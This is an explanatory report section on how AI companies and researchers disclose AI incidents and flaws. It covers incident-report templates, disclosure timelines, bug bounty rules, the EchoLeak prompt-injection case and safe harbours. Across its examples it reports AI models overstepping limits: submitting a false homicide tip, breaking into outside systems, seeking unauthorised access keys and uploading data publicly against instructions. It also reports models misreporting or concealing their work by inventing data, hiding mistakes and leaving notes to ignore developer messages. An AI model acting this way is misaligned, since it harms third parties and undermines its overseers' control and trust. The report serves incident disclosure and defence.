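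Companies must also choose where to publish. OpenAI wrote a frank report about an internal model that behaved so badly that the company took it offline to build new safeguards. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI did not share the report on its official account because it worried that readers would see it as self-promotion. The worry is reasonable, since calling a model dangerous also implies that it is powerful. But leaving the report off the official account means that fewer of the people who might need the warning will see it.

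### What a useful account contains

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template for incident reports. They also cite a list of components that Dixon and Frase drew up in 2025 for a mandatory reporting scheme: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. Readers need the context to understand why a system failed. It includes what users and agents did, whether anyone had changed the task or the agent's permissions, which safeguards were officially in place, and who had approved them.

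The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police shows what each part might contain. The details in the table come from Anthropic's report, police statements, and two news accounts, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) and Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

| Part of the account | Why readers need it | The false tip |
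|---|---|---|
| System and version | Other users of the model can check their own logs | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Task and instructions | Others can judge whether it could happen to them | In an automated test, the model made up and carried out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. They did not forbid submitting forms. |
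| What happened | Readers can compare it with rumours | The model filled in a police form about a real unsolved murder with an invented sighting, leaving the name and contact fields blank |
| Who was affected, and how badly | Victims can protect themselves | The tip entered the police department's records. The notification email went to spam, and no detective saw it. |
| Dates | Readers can work out the delays | Sent on 18 July, found on 28 September, reported to the police on 7 October |
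| Cause | Others can look for the same weakness | Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content for its task |
| Fix | Readers can judge whether it matches the cause | Anthropic ended the test, cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations and began changing its training |
| What remains unknown | Readers know which conclusions may change | Whether the company's monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour, and whether there are more cases |

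The most useful detail for another company is that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Anyone who runs a web-browsing agent can check its instructions for the same gap in a few minutes. Anthropic's general diagnosis is less helpful. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributed most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. That hardly fits the false tip, because no restriction prevented the model from submitting the form.

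A public account should also agree with what the organisation has said in private. After the June 2026 breach of the Australian Medicare portal, OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, in a private email that its agent had created and read back a small test file on the server, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said publicly that the agent had written files to an internal server, but Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate this. Anyone relying on that account therefore had reason to doubt Albanese's claim, even though OpenAI's own email largely supported it.

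Accounts with little detail are a problem for researchers too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, searched public documents for incidents involving AI agents and included those with enough detail in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It found that many public descriptions contained so little information that they were hard to grade. Of the incidents it included, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post, which probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how often its agents misbehave. METR also could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had missed or not disclosed.

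### What to leave out

In its October report, Anthropic did not name the organisations whose websites its models had misused. It explained that the organisations had asked it not to, and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. It withheld some details of each case for the same reason. Telling readers what is missing and why is good practice because it lets them distinguish a deliberate omission from an oversight.

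A reasonable rule is to describe the kind of weakness, its effect and a check that others can run, without giving the steps needed to repeat the attack. The marketplace could write that an instruction hidden in a product review made its assistant send out sellers' records. That would be enough for another company to test its own assistant. The exact wording of the planted review would mostly help someone who wanted to try the attack elsewhere. The account should also omit victims' personal details and anything that would reveal to a suspect what investigators know.

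Omitting details from an account of an incident makes the rest harder to check. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, and readers could check this for the false tip only because the Philadelphia police came forward the same day. The police confirmed that the harm was small and revealed why. Novaknown points out that the spam filter and the department's review rules limited the damage, and that nothing on Anthropic's side had caught the tip. When an incident affects another organisation, it helps if that organisation publishes its own account.

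### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced a procedure for disclosing misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The procedure covers behaviour during both training and use, and OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when it is unsure how much an incident matters.

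Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case. The company's safety and alignment teams then review it and put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. The third track is for larger investigations, which take longer and will generally be for complex cases that involve other organisations. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but security concerns, legal duties or the need to let others fix a flaw can delay the details. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership.

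OpenAI published its first six reports with the announcement:

- An unreleased model left itself notes that included directions to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 of them.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model went looking for access keys that nobody had given it, and made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones.
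- On two occasions, models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services without asking the user.
- Models in training runs that should have been separate exchanged requests and answers through an internal software store.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public hosting services, despite instructions to use only local files.

None of these reports describes an injury or a large loss, so the incidents would probably not have been disclosed under the reporting laws. The reports are also more useful to other developers than a general statement about safety, because each describes a behaviour that developers can search for in their own logs.

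OpenAI's own staff make every decision in the process, including on appeal. The company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, which suggests that the current criteria leave a lot to judgement. Nobody outside the company knows how many cases the reviewers rejected. Around the time OpenAI was asking Congress to require prompt notice when a model gets around security controls, researchers said the company's agents had used at least ten websites that it had not disclosed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Publishing the number of flagged and rejected cases, which an auditor could check, would partly answer this objection.

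The targets are also loosest for the incidents that matter most to outsiders. The Medicare breach involved another organisation and needed a complex investigation, so it would most likely have been placed on the track with no fixed target. OpenAI's six reports did not include it, although the company had emailed Services Australia about it six days earlier. Like the legal deadlines, the targets do not cover the time before detection. The oldest of the six incidents happened in October 2025, eleven months before OpenAI published its report.

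### Where the time went in two cases

The delay between an incident and its publication has three parts: the time until the organisation detects the incident, the time until it privately tells the affected party, and the time until somebody publishes. Each part has different causes and remedies.

For the false tip, CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives the date of the private notice, and Novaknown gives the date of detection. Most of the Medicare dates come from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age arranged into a timeline. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government made that incident public on 24 September. The table uses Australian dates for Medicare. AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* dates the breach to 18 June,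 which was still the date in California.

| | False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July | 19 June |
| Company detects it | 28 September | By 12 August |
| Company tells the affected party | 7 October | 10 September |
| First public account | 9 October | 24 September |
| **Event to detection** | 72 days | At most 54 days |
| **Detection to private notice** | 9 days | At least 29 days |
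| **Private notice to publication** | 2 days | 14 days |
| **Total** | 83 days | 97 days |

Both companies were slow to detect the events because they found them only by going back through old records. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Anthropic began its review in July with cybersecurity tests and left lower-risk tests, such as those involving random web pages, until last. This order was sensible, but it left a false statement in the records of a murder case all summer.

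A third case took much longer to detect. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's first review, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a separate batch of records, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The company reported three other break-ins on 30 July but did not disclose this one until 9 September.

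The companies had more control over the second interval. Anthropic said it told the police as soon as it had completed its technical review. OpenAI said it had also waited for its investigation to finish, and later apologised for waiting. But according to Novaknown, Anthropic shut down the test on the day it found the tip, so it knew enough to act nine days before it told the police.

A notice also has to reach someone who can use it. OpenAI's email, which described a "security vulnerability", reached the public inbox at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday, and Services Australia's staff noticed it on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. The government caused part of that delay, but a phone call to the agency's head of security, followed by an email that began by saying an OpenAI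 agent had entered the portal, would probably have reached the right people sooner.

The third interval was short in Philadelphia, perhaps because the police had nothing to repair. They only had to find the tip in their records and write a statement, which took two days. Services Australia had to confirm and fix a flaw in its portal, which is a good reason to wait two weeks before saying anything publicly.

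### Publishing early or waiting

Publishing an account early lets others protect themselves. If Anthropic had published in late September, other police forces and public agencies could have started checking their own forms for machine-written submissions sooner. Early publication can also keep a story from being exaggerated as it spreads. The portal in the Medicare incident publishes aggregate statistics, and both OpenAI and the government said they had no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Any account of the incident should say so in its first paragraph, because Albanese called it a "hack", and many people who hear that word next to the name of a national health scheme will imagine stolen medical records.

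The party that publishes first chooses how the incident is described. In the tabled messages, Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Parties usually handle this by agreeing on a date in advance, with either side free to publish earlier if the story leaks.

The best reason to delay publishing an account is that it can help attackers. Services Australia did not confirm the flaw in its portal until 15 September. If OpenAI had published on the day it sent its email, it would have directed attackers to an unfixed flaw in a government server. This reason is much weaker once attackers are already using a flaw, because withholding the account then mainly keeps defenders uninformed.

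Publication can also harm an investigation. A thief who reads that a company has noticed a break-in may destroy evidence or move the stolen data. The danger is smaller in a control incident, because there is no human culprit to warn. Companies that cite an investigation as a reason for silence should therefore say what publication would put at risk.

A published account can also contain errors. Anthropic's July account covered three break-ins, and the company later had to add a fourth. A premature statement about the cause can do more damage than a wrong count, because other organisations may spend weeks guarding against the wrong thing.

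These reasons for delay apply mainly to the public account and are much weaker for private notice. An unfinished review, for example, can justify postponing a public report but seldom justifies leaving the affected party uninformed. Telling the Philadelphia police about the tip on 28 September would not have helped an attacker, and it might have helped the investigation. The police found the submission after a single meeting with Anthropic.

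### Publishing in stages

An organisation can avoid some of this conflict by publishing what it has confirmed, saying what it does not yet know, and adding the rest later. Anthropic did this with the break-ins by its models, publishing a first account on 30 July and an update, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, on 31 August, while the analysis continued. The update described the practices the company wanted from testers who use models with reduced safeguards. Other developers could consider the same precautions without waiting for a full explanation.

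The explanation followed on 9 September. Anthropic found that Claude had tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company conceded that this behaviour was more serious than what its earlier system cards had described. It also disclosed the January break-in and announced an initial eight-week investigation by METR. If Anthropic had waited until then to publish anything, the public would have heard nothing for another six weeks.

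For the marketplace whose assistant leaked sellers' records, a staged account might look like this:

| Stage | Publish | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, with the letters to sellers | The assistant leaked the names and licence numbers of about 4,000 sellers. The company has cut its access to those records and is investigating the cause. It will publish an update in two weeks. | The planted review, and any theory about the cause that engineers have not confirmed |
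| Two weeks later | An instruction hidden in a product review caused the leak. Companies whose assistants read text written by customers should check what else those assistants can reach. | The exact wording of the instruction |
| After the final report to the authorities | Full dates, the cause, the repairs, a corrected number of sellers, and any questions still open | Sellers' details, and the wording if it still works on other assistants |

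Publishing in stages works badly if readers see only the first version. Someone who read about three break-ins in July may never learn of the fourth, so the organisation should add a dated correction to the original page as well as publishing a new page. It should also commit to a date for the next update, because otherwise a company can publish two vague sentences, take credit for openness and never return to the subject.

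Even a short first notice can be dangerous if it names a system that still has an open flaw. The organisation can instead describe the event without naming the system, or wait until the flaw is fixed. OpenAI's framework allows an initial notice before an investigation ends but does not require one. Requiring one for larger investigations, with an exception for unfixed flaws, would set a deadline for cases that now have none.

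## Handling flaw reports from outside researchers

Outside researchers sometimes find a flaw before anyone has exploited it, so the organisation can fix it before it causes harm. The organisation needs a way to receive the report and an agreement with the researcher about when to publish. AI companies have mostly borrowed their procedure from coordinated disclosure in ordinary software, and parts of it fit AI badly.

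### From first contact to credit

A *vulnerability disclosure programme* accepts reports without paying for them, while a *bug bounty* pays for valid ones. The table lists the usual steps alongside the bug bounty rules that Anthropic published in May 2026 on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programmes.

| Step | What happens | Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and scope | The company publishes an address for reports and lists the products and flaws it will consider | Flaws in infrastructure and code are in scope. Phishing, denial-of-service attacks and jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safety training) are not. |
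| Receipt | The company confirms that it has the report | Within three business days |
| Reproduction | Engineers repeat the researcher's steps to confirm the flaw | The researcher must supply a working demonstration. Anthropic may close theoretical reports written by AI. |
| Severity rating | The company judges how much damage an attacker could do | Flaws in preview and beta products count as less important for the first month |
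| Fix | Engineers remove the flaw or limit its effects | Prompt action as far as feasible, with no fixed deadline |
| Notice to others affected | The company warns suppliers, customers or developers with the same flaw | Anthropic may share details to get a flaw fixed, and researchers may report similar flaws to other organisations |
| Publication | The company and the researcher publish at an agreed time | The researcher waits for Anthropic's written confirmation |
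| Credit | The company names the researcher, if the researcher agrees, and pays any bounty | Only the first reproducible report of a flaw earns a reward |

The publication rule gives Anthropic a lot of control over when researchers can publish. The company says it fully supports their right to publish, but it asks them to tell nobody about a flaw until it has given written confirmation. The rules set no deadline for that confirmation, although they refer researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines. A fixed limit, like CERT/CC's 45 days, would prevent a vendor from postponing publication indefinitely.

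### A flaw that appears only sometimes

In ordinary software, the same steps usually trigger the same bug. A language model's output is normally partly random, so a prompt that produces a leak or a dangerous answer once may produce a harmless answer the next time. An engineer who cannot reproduce the flaw may then close a valid report.

Suppose a flaw appears in 5% of tries. The probability that *n* independent tries all miss it is 0.95^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once, an engineer needs that probability to be 0.05 or less. This takes 59 tries, since the probability is about 0.051 after 58 tries and 0.048 after 59.

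| How often the flaw appears | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Chance that 20 tries all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | Almost zero |
| 20% | 14 | 1% |
| 5% | 59 | 36% |
| 1% | 299 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 98% |

If engineers repair a flaw, then run the prompt 59 times and see no failure, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the flaw now appears in less than about 5% of tries. That may not be good enough for a popular product. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, an assistant that handles a million similar requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day. Attackers can also retry, and one who sends 59 messages has about a 95% chance of triggering a flaw that appears in 5% of tries.

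The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that the failure rate stays the same. But the developer may have updated the model since the researcher tested it, or the engineer's test account may lack the documents and earlier messages that set off the flaw. A useful report therefore gives the model version, the date, the settings, and the full input. It also gives the number of tries and failures, because "it failed 3 times in 60" is much easier to check than "it sometimes fails".

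### Flaws that many products share

A flaw in a common component or technique can affect dozens of companies at once. In November 2026 the security firm Alt Security reported dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI assistants to other computer systems. According to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), all five flaws that the researchers had publicly identified had fixes, but many they had reported privately did not.

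When several vendors share a flaw, it is hard to choose one publication date. Waiting for the slowest vendor keeps the other vendors' customers uninformed, while publishing sooner exposes the slowest vendor's customers. Researchers can publish vendor by vendor as each fix arrives, but an attacker may read about one product and try the same attack on another that hasn't been fixed.

Some vendors may not respond to flaw reports at all. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, recall that researchers told several providers of commercial language models about an attack that used invisible changes to text. The researchers got little response, and most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time.

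A researcher may not know where to send a report. For example, a travel company's chatbot may run on another developer's model, and the company may not say whose. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies forward relevant reports to the developer, or disclose which AI services they use and point researchers to the right policy.

### Flaws without a complete fix

When ordinary software has a bug, an engineer can often find the faulty line and rewrite it. A model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and no single number causes the flaw. Engineers can retrain the model or filter its inputs, but these measures usually make a failure rarer without ruling it out.

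Some companies exclude model flaws from their bug bounties on the grounds that they are hard to fix. OpenAI says in its policy that they are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google has said that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Both points are fair, but a company can often limit the damage from a flaw it cannot fix in the model. For example, if an assistant has no means of sending data outside the company, a hidden instruction cannot make it do so.

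A complete fix may never come, so the researcher and the company need to agree on another condition for publishing. They could set a measurable target, such as fewer than one failure in 1,000 tries, or publish once the company has blocked the worst consequence. They should then state in the published account that the flaw remains, so that customers do not assume it has been fixed.

### Which flaws vendors accept

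Piao and colleagues studied how AI companies treat such reports by examining 264 vendors from the research firm Gartner's product lists. They looked for each vendor's reporting policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines, and tracked changes up to August 2025.

No public reporting channel could be found at 36% of the vendors. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact address. 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some of the flaws they named.

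| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up information) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accept reports of flaws that break a familiar security rule, such as keeping one customer's data hidden from another. They are much less likely to accept reports that a model gives dangerous or false answers. Eight vendors justified their exclusions by saying the reports showed too little impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five cited a lack of reproducibility, which puts researchers at a disadvantage when a flaw appears in only 5% of tries.

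There is a practical case for these exclusions. Anyone can get a chatbot to say something false, and a company that paid for each example would soon have no time to review reports of stolen data. Google also argues that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who attempts it. This is a good reason to exclude jailbreaks that make a chatbot swear, but a weak reason to exclude those that help the user hurt somebody else.

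The exclusions also cover many of the problems that reach the public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database that Piao and colleagues linked to vendors in their sample, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The database's bias towards newsworthy failures may inflate the 41% figure. Piao and colleagues recommend separate channels for reporting and tracking these problems, and do not insist that bug bounties cover them.

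Some companies have channels for outside researchers to report flaws. Anthropic's security bounty page directs people who find jailbreaks to a separate email address, and Anthropic (2025) also ran an invitation-only bounty for jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, that offered another route for reporting AI problems but did not pay for those reports.

A policy that does not mention AI may still cover AI flaws. The policy for the coding tool Cursor did not mention them, but its developer fixed one that let a prompt injection run code on a user's machine. The study also had no access to private bounty programmes, so its figures describe what a researcher can learn before reporting a flaw. This matters because a researcher who expects a rejection may never write the report.

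### Proposals for a shared system

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues in March 2025, proposes a common system for reporting AI flaws. Two of the co-authors, Cohen and Sherrets, summarise its main proposals in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. Researchers would file standardised flaw reports under clear rules of engagement, and developers would give legal protection to those who act in good faith. A central hub would collect the reports, analyse them and share them between organisations, because a flaw in one model often affects others.

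Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models (large models that others build products on) offered outside evaluators comprehensive legal protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard statement that companies can use to authorise good-faith research on their AI systems. Companies no longer need to write their own, but the statement protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

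Reporting has become somewhat more standardised. Piao and colleagues write that by August 2025 HackerOne and its competitor Bugcrowd had both added a recognised list of ten risks in language-model applications to their categories of flaws. Shared categories make reports easier to sort, but an engineer can't learn from a category alone how many tries the researcher made.

CERT/CC, MITRE and the Frontier Model Forum already do parts of the hub's work. But the forum's agreement is between companies, and a jailbreak may not count as the kind of software flaw that CERT/CC handles. An independent researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on five developers' models may still have to write to all five.

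### EchoLeak, from report to publication

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, where it can read a user's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that could let an outsider obtain information from Copilot without the user clicking on anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

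The dates below come from Goldman and from the flaw's record in the public catalogue run by GCVE (2025).

| Step | EchoLeak in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Contact and receipt | In January, Aim reported the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles such reports for all Microsoft products |
| Severity rating | Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10, or "critical" |
| Fix | Microsoft reserved an identifier, CVE-2025-32711, on 9 April and attempted a fix that month. It found further problems in May and had fixed them by 11 June. |
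| Notice to others affected | Microsoft's customers had nothing to install. Aim hoped that its publication would alert other vendors with similar flaws. |
| Publication | Aim published its research on 11 June, and Microsoft published the CVE record the same day |
| Credit | Microsoft publicly thanked Aim for finding and reporting the flaw |

Microsoft said that the flaw had not affected any customers and, according to Windows Central, that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data. On 14 June CISA recorded the flaw's exploitation as "none". This is reassuring, but outsiders could not check it because the best evidence would be in the logs of Microsoft and its customers.

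The severity rating was also debatable. NIST's US National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw 7.5, or "high". Microsoft and NIST both assumed that an attacker could easily cause a serious loss of confidential data, but only Microsoft assumed that the damage could spread beyond the faulty component and that an attacker could alter some data. A company that fixes all critical flaws first would have prioritised EchoLeak only if it used Microsoft's score.

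The critical flaw took five months to fix, more than three times CERT/CC's 45 days. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that this was very much on the high side. He said the flaw was so new that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about it.

Aim's decision to wait still seems right. Microsoft could repair Copilot on its own servers, so publishing in March would have helped attackers find the flaw without giving customers a patch to install. However, customers lost the chance to restrict what Copilot could read in the meantime. The case for waiting would have been much weaker if Microsoft had stopped working on a fix.

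Gruss does not think the repair fixed the underlying weakness. An agent processes trusted instructions and untrusted text together, so an email can influence it in ways its designers did not intend. Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points and failed. Gruss expects a lasting solution to require either a new design or mandatory controls around every agent.

### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

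Aim and Microsoft agreed on what had happened with EchoLeak and when to publish. A case in October 2026 went less smoothly. Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, sent AI agents to look for weaknesses under Anthropic's bug bounty. Abdullahi reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026) that the agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours.

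The fullest account of the dispute is in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of Washington Post reporting. Cathedral's draft report said its researchers had reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and internal chats about advanced models. Cathedral argued that weaknesses in ordinary office software could endanger even the most advanced organisations, and called the finding a wake-up call for American companies. It said it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice.

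Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These held some business contacts and basic account records, but the company said the researchers had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It added that Cathedral had tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed before turning to the commercial tools. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access that day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, not following all the bounty rules, and not fully disclosing what it had done inside the systems.

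Some of these statements are compatible. The 12 hours may not include the failed attempts, and Cathedral could be right about the weakness and still have broken the rules while demonstrating it. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. He considered the risk from connected third-party software common and difficult, but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

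Anthropic's May rules, if they still applied in October, cover the company's infrastructure, but it is unclear whether that includes software it rents from others. The rules do offer a discretionary $100 for flaws that a third party fixes with Anthropic's coordination, which suggests that such reports are welcome.

The rules on conduct are clearer. Researchers may do only what is necessary to prove that a flaw exists. They may not read communications unless they come across them by accident, may not keep any data, and must report whatever they saw. A list of chat channels might have proved that the agents had gained access, without opening any conversations. Whether Cathedral went further than necessary depends on which messages its agents opened and why, which neither company has established in its public statements. An independent examiner could compare both companies' logs.

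Cathedral and Anthropic each had a commercial interest in their version of events. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack, and Anthropic was three weeks from its stock market debut. AI agents make such disputes more likely, because an agent can open hundreds of files before a person decides that the flaw is proven. Before starting a test, researchers who use agents should set limits on what the agents may read.

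### What a safe harbour covers

A researcher who breaks into a system, even to help its owner, may be breaking the law. A *safe harbour* for researchers is an organisation's promise not to take legal action over research done in good faith. (The term can also mean protection, usually set by law, for organisations that report their own incidents.) Piao and colleagues found safe harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and in 18% of the others.

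How far a company's promise protects researchers depends on its wording. Anthropic's May rules protect researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow its policy, but Anthropic alone decides who has done so. In a dispute like the one with Cathedral, the company making the accusation would also decide whether its promise applied. The code-hosting platform GitHub promises not to pursue civil or criminal action over accidental or good-faith violations, and not to report them to the police.

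A company can waive only its own legal claims. Cathedral's agents went through other companies' software, and the salary records concerned individual employees. Anthropic could promise not to sue, but it could not promise this on behalf of the software vendors or the employees. GitHub partly addresses this problem by asking affected third parties to commit to taking no legal action before it shares the substance of a researcher's report with them. It shares the researcher's name only with written permission.

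A company cannot stop a public prosecutor from charging an outside researcher. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer seek charges for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, according to CyberScoop. This policy does not prevent private lawsuits or bind prosecutors in other countries. It is also unclear how far it protects someone who tests a model for discriminatory answers, since that may not count as security research. HackerOne has urged the department to extend the policy to good-faith AI research.

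*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* reports that, besides lawsuits, researchers fear losing their accounts for violating the terms of service, which has happened at several companies. Anthropic's safe harbour refers only to legal action. A researcher who loses an account may be unable to finish a study or check whether a repair worked, so a promise not to suspend accounts for good-faith testing would be a useful addition.

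The company still has duties to the people in its records. HackerOne notes that some privacy laws are unclear about what counts as a reportable data breach, and that a clear statement authorising research may help distinguish a test from a breach. That statement may not be enough if the researcher has seen salaries or private messages. The company should record what the researcher saw and ask for written confirmation that no copies remain, because a regulator may want to see both.

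## Why organisations stay silent and what makes reporting pay

Reporting laws don't cover many AI incidents, and even when a law applies, regulators often depend on the organisation to report the incident. Disclosure usually does the organisation some immediate harm, which it may avoid by staying silent if nobody finds out.

### What a company stands to lose

A report detailed enough to help other engineers can also help someone suing the company. Hoefer notes that a candid report may show what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would otherwise have to work hard to establish. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes this effect in cyber insurance, where insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury investigators'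 findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

Companies also struggle to estimate what a lawsuit would cost. Eastland (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, setting up disputes over who pays. A deployer whose agent damages another firm's records may not know whether it or the model's developer is liable. Its lawyers will probably advise it to say little until it knows.

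An organisation that discloses a leak may lose customers to a rival that had the same problem and kept quiet. In a 2025 survey by HiddenLayer, 45% of organisations said they had chosen not to report an AI security incident because they feared for their reputation. HiddenLayer sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits from alarming results. Respondents may also have had very different events in mind, from minor faults to breaches they were legally required to report.

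Reporting can also attract regulators. OpenAI's notice to the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach led to an investigation. A company that doesn't report a similar incident avoids that scrutiny, at least until someone discovers the incident.

A full account may also reveal how a company trains or tests its models. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting AI agent incidents, cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a case in which worries about exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting. This obstacle is real but often overstated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, points out that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know. The company can give more sensitive details to the government in confidence, provided the government keeps them secure.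 In its account of the false police tip, Anthropic told other developers which instruction was missing while revealing very little about how it builds its models.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds competition law and contracts to the legal barriers. Rival developers may worry that regular meetings about incidents will look like collusion, and a supplier may have promised a customer not to discuss its systems.

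Companies also stay silent because they do not yet know what happened. An early statement may turn out to be wrong, but each week of investigation makes the delay harder to explain.

Even a company that handles disclosure well receives only a small part of the benefit. Its competitors learn from its mistake for free, while it pays the legal fees and loses customers.

### An illustration of the choice

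Suppose, using invented figures, that disclosing an incident costs a company $10 million in legal fees, lost business and staff time. If the company conceals the incident, it pays nothing unless somebody finds out, in which case it pays the same $10 million plus a $30 million penalty.

If disclosing an incident costs a company $10 million and being discovered after staying silent costs $40 million, silence costs *p* × $40 million on average, where *p* is the chance of discovery. That is less than $10 million when *p* is below 25%, so a company that considers only its expected costs will stay silent unless it thinks *p* is higher than that.

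Suppose the government creates a safe harbour for organisations that report their own incidents. This cuts the cost of voluntary disclosure to $4 million and leaves the other costs unchanged. Silence is then cheaper only if *p* × $40 million is less than $4 million, so the threshold falls to 10%.

The table shows the threshold for some other combinations. In every row, a company that conceals an incident and gets caught pays $10 million plus the penalty.

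| Cost of voluntary disclosure | Penalty for concealment | Silence is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | None | 100% |
| $10 million | $1 million | 91% |
| $10 million | $30 million | 25% |
| $10 million | $90 million | 10% |
| $4 million | $30 million | 10% |
| $4 million | None | 40% |

The government would have to triple the penalty to $90 million to match the safe harbour with penalties alone. The $1 million row uses the maximum penalty that New York's attorney general can seek for a first violation of the RAISE Act. With no other penalty for concealment, a company in this example would report only if someone were almost certain to find out.

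The chance of discovery grows with time, though the calculation treats it as a single known number. If there is a 5% chance each year that an employee or an outside researcher reveals the incident, the total chance passes 25% in the sixth year. The executives who chose silence may have left by then, so their incentives can differ from the company's.

The calculation also leaves out harm to others. A company's silence may allow the same attack to succeed against other companies, or prevent victims from protecting themselves. Conscience and the wish to be known for openness are left out too. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications although no law clearly required it to.

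Outsiders are more likely to discover an incident when an agent has touched somebody else's system. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, writes that AI firms often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. When a company's own firewall blocks an upload, nobody outside the company sees it. If companies weigh the chance of discovery when deciding whether to report, they will be least likely to report near misses like this.

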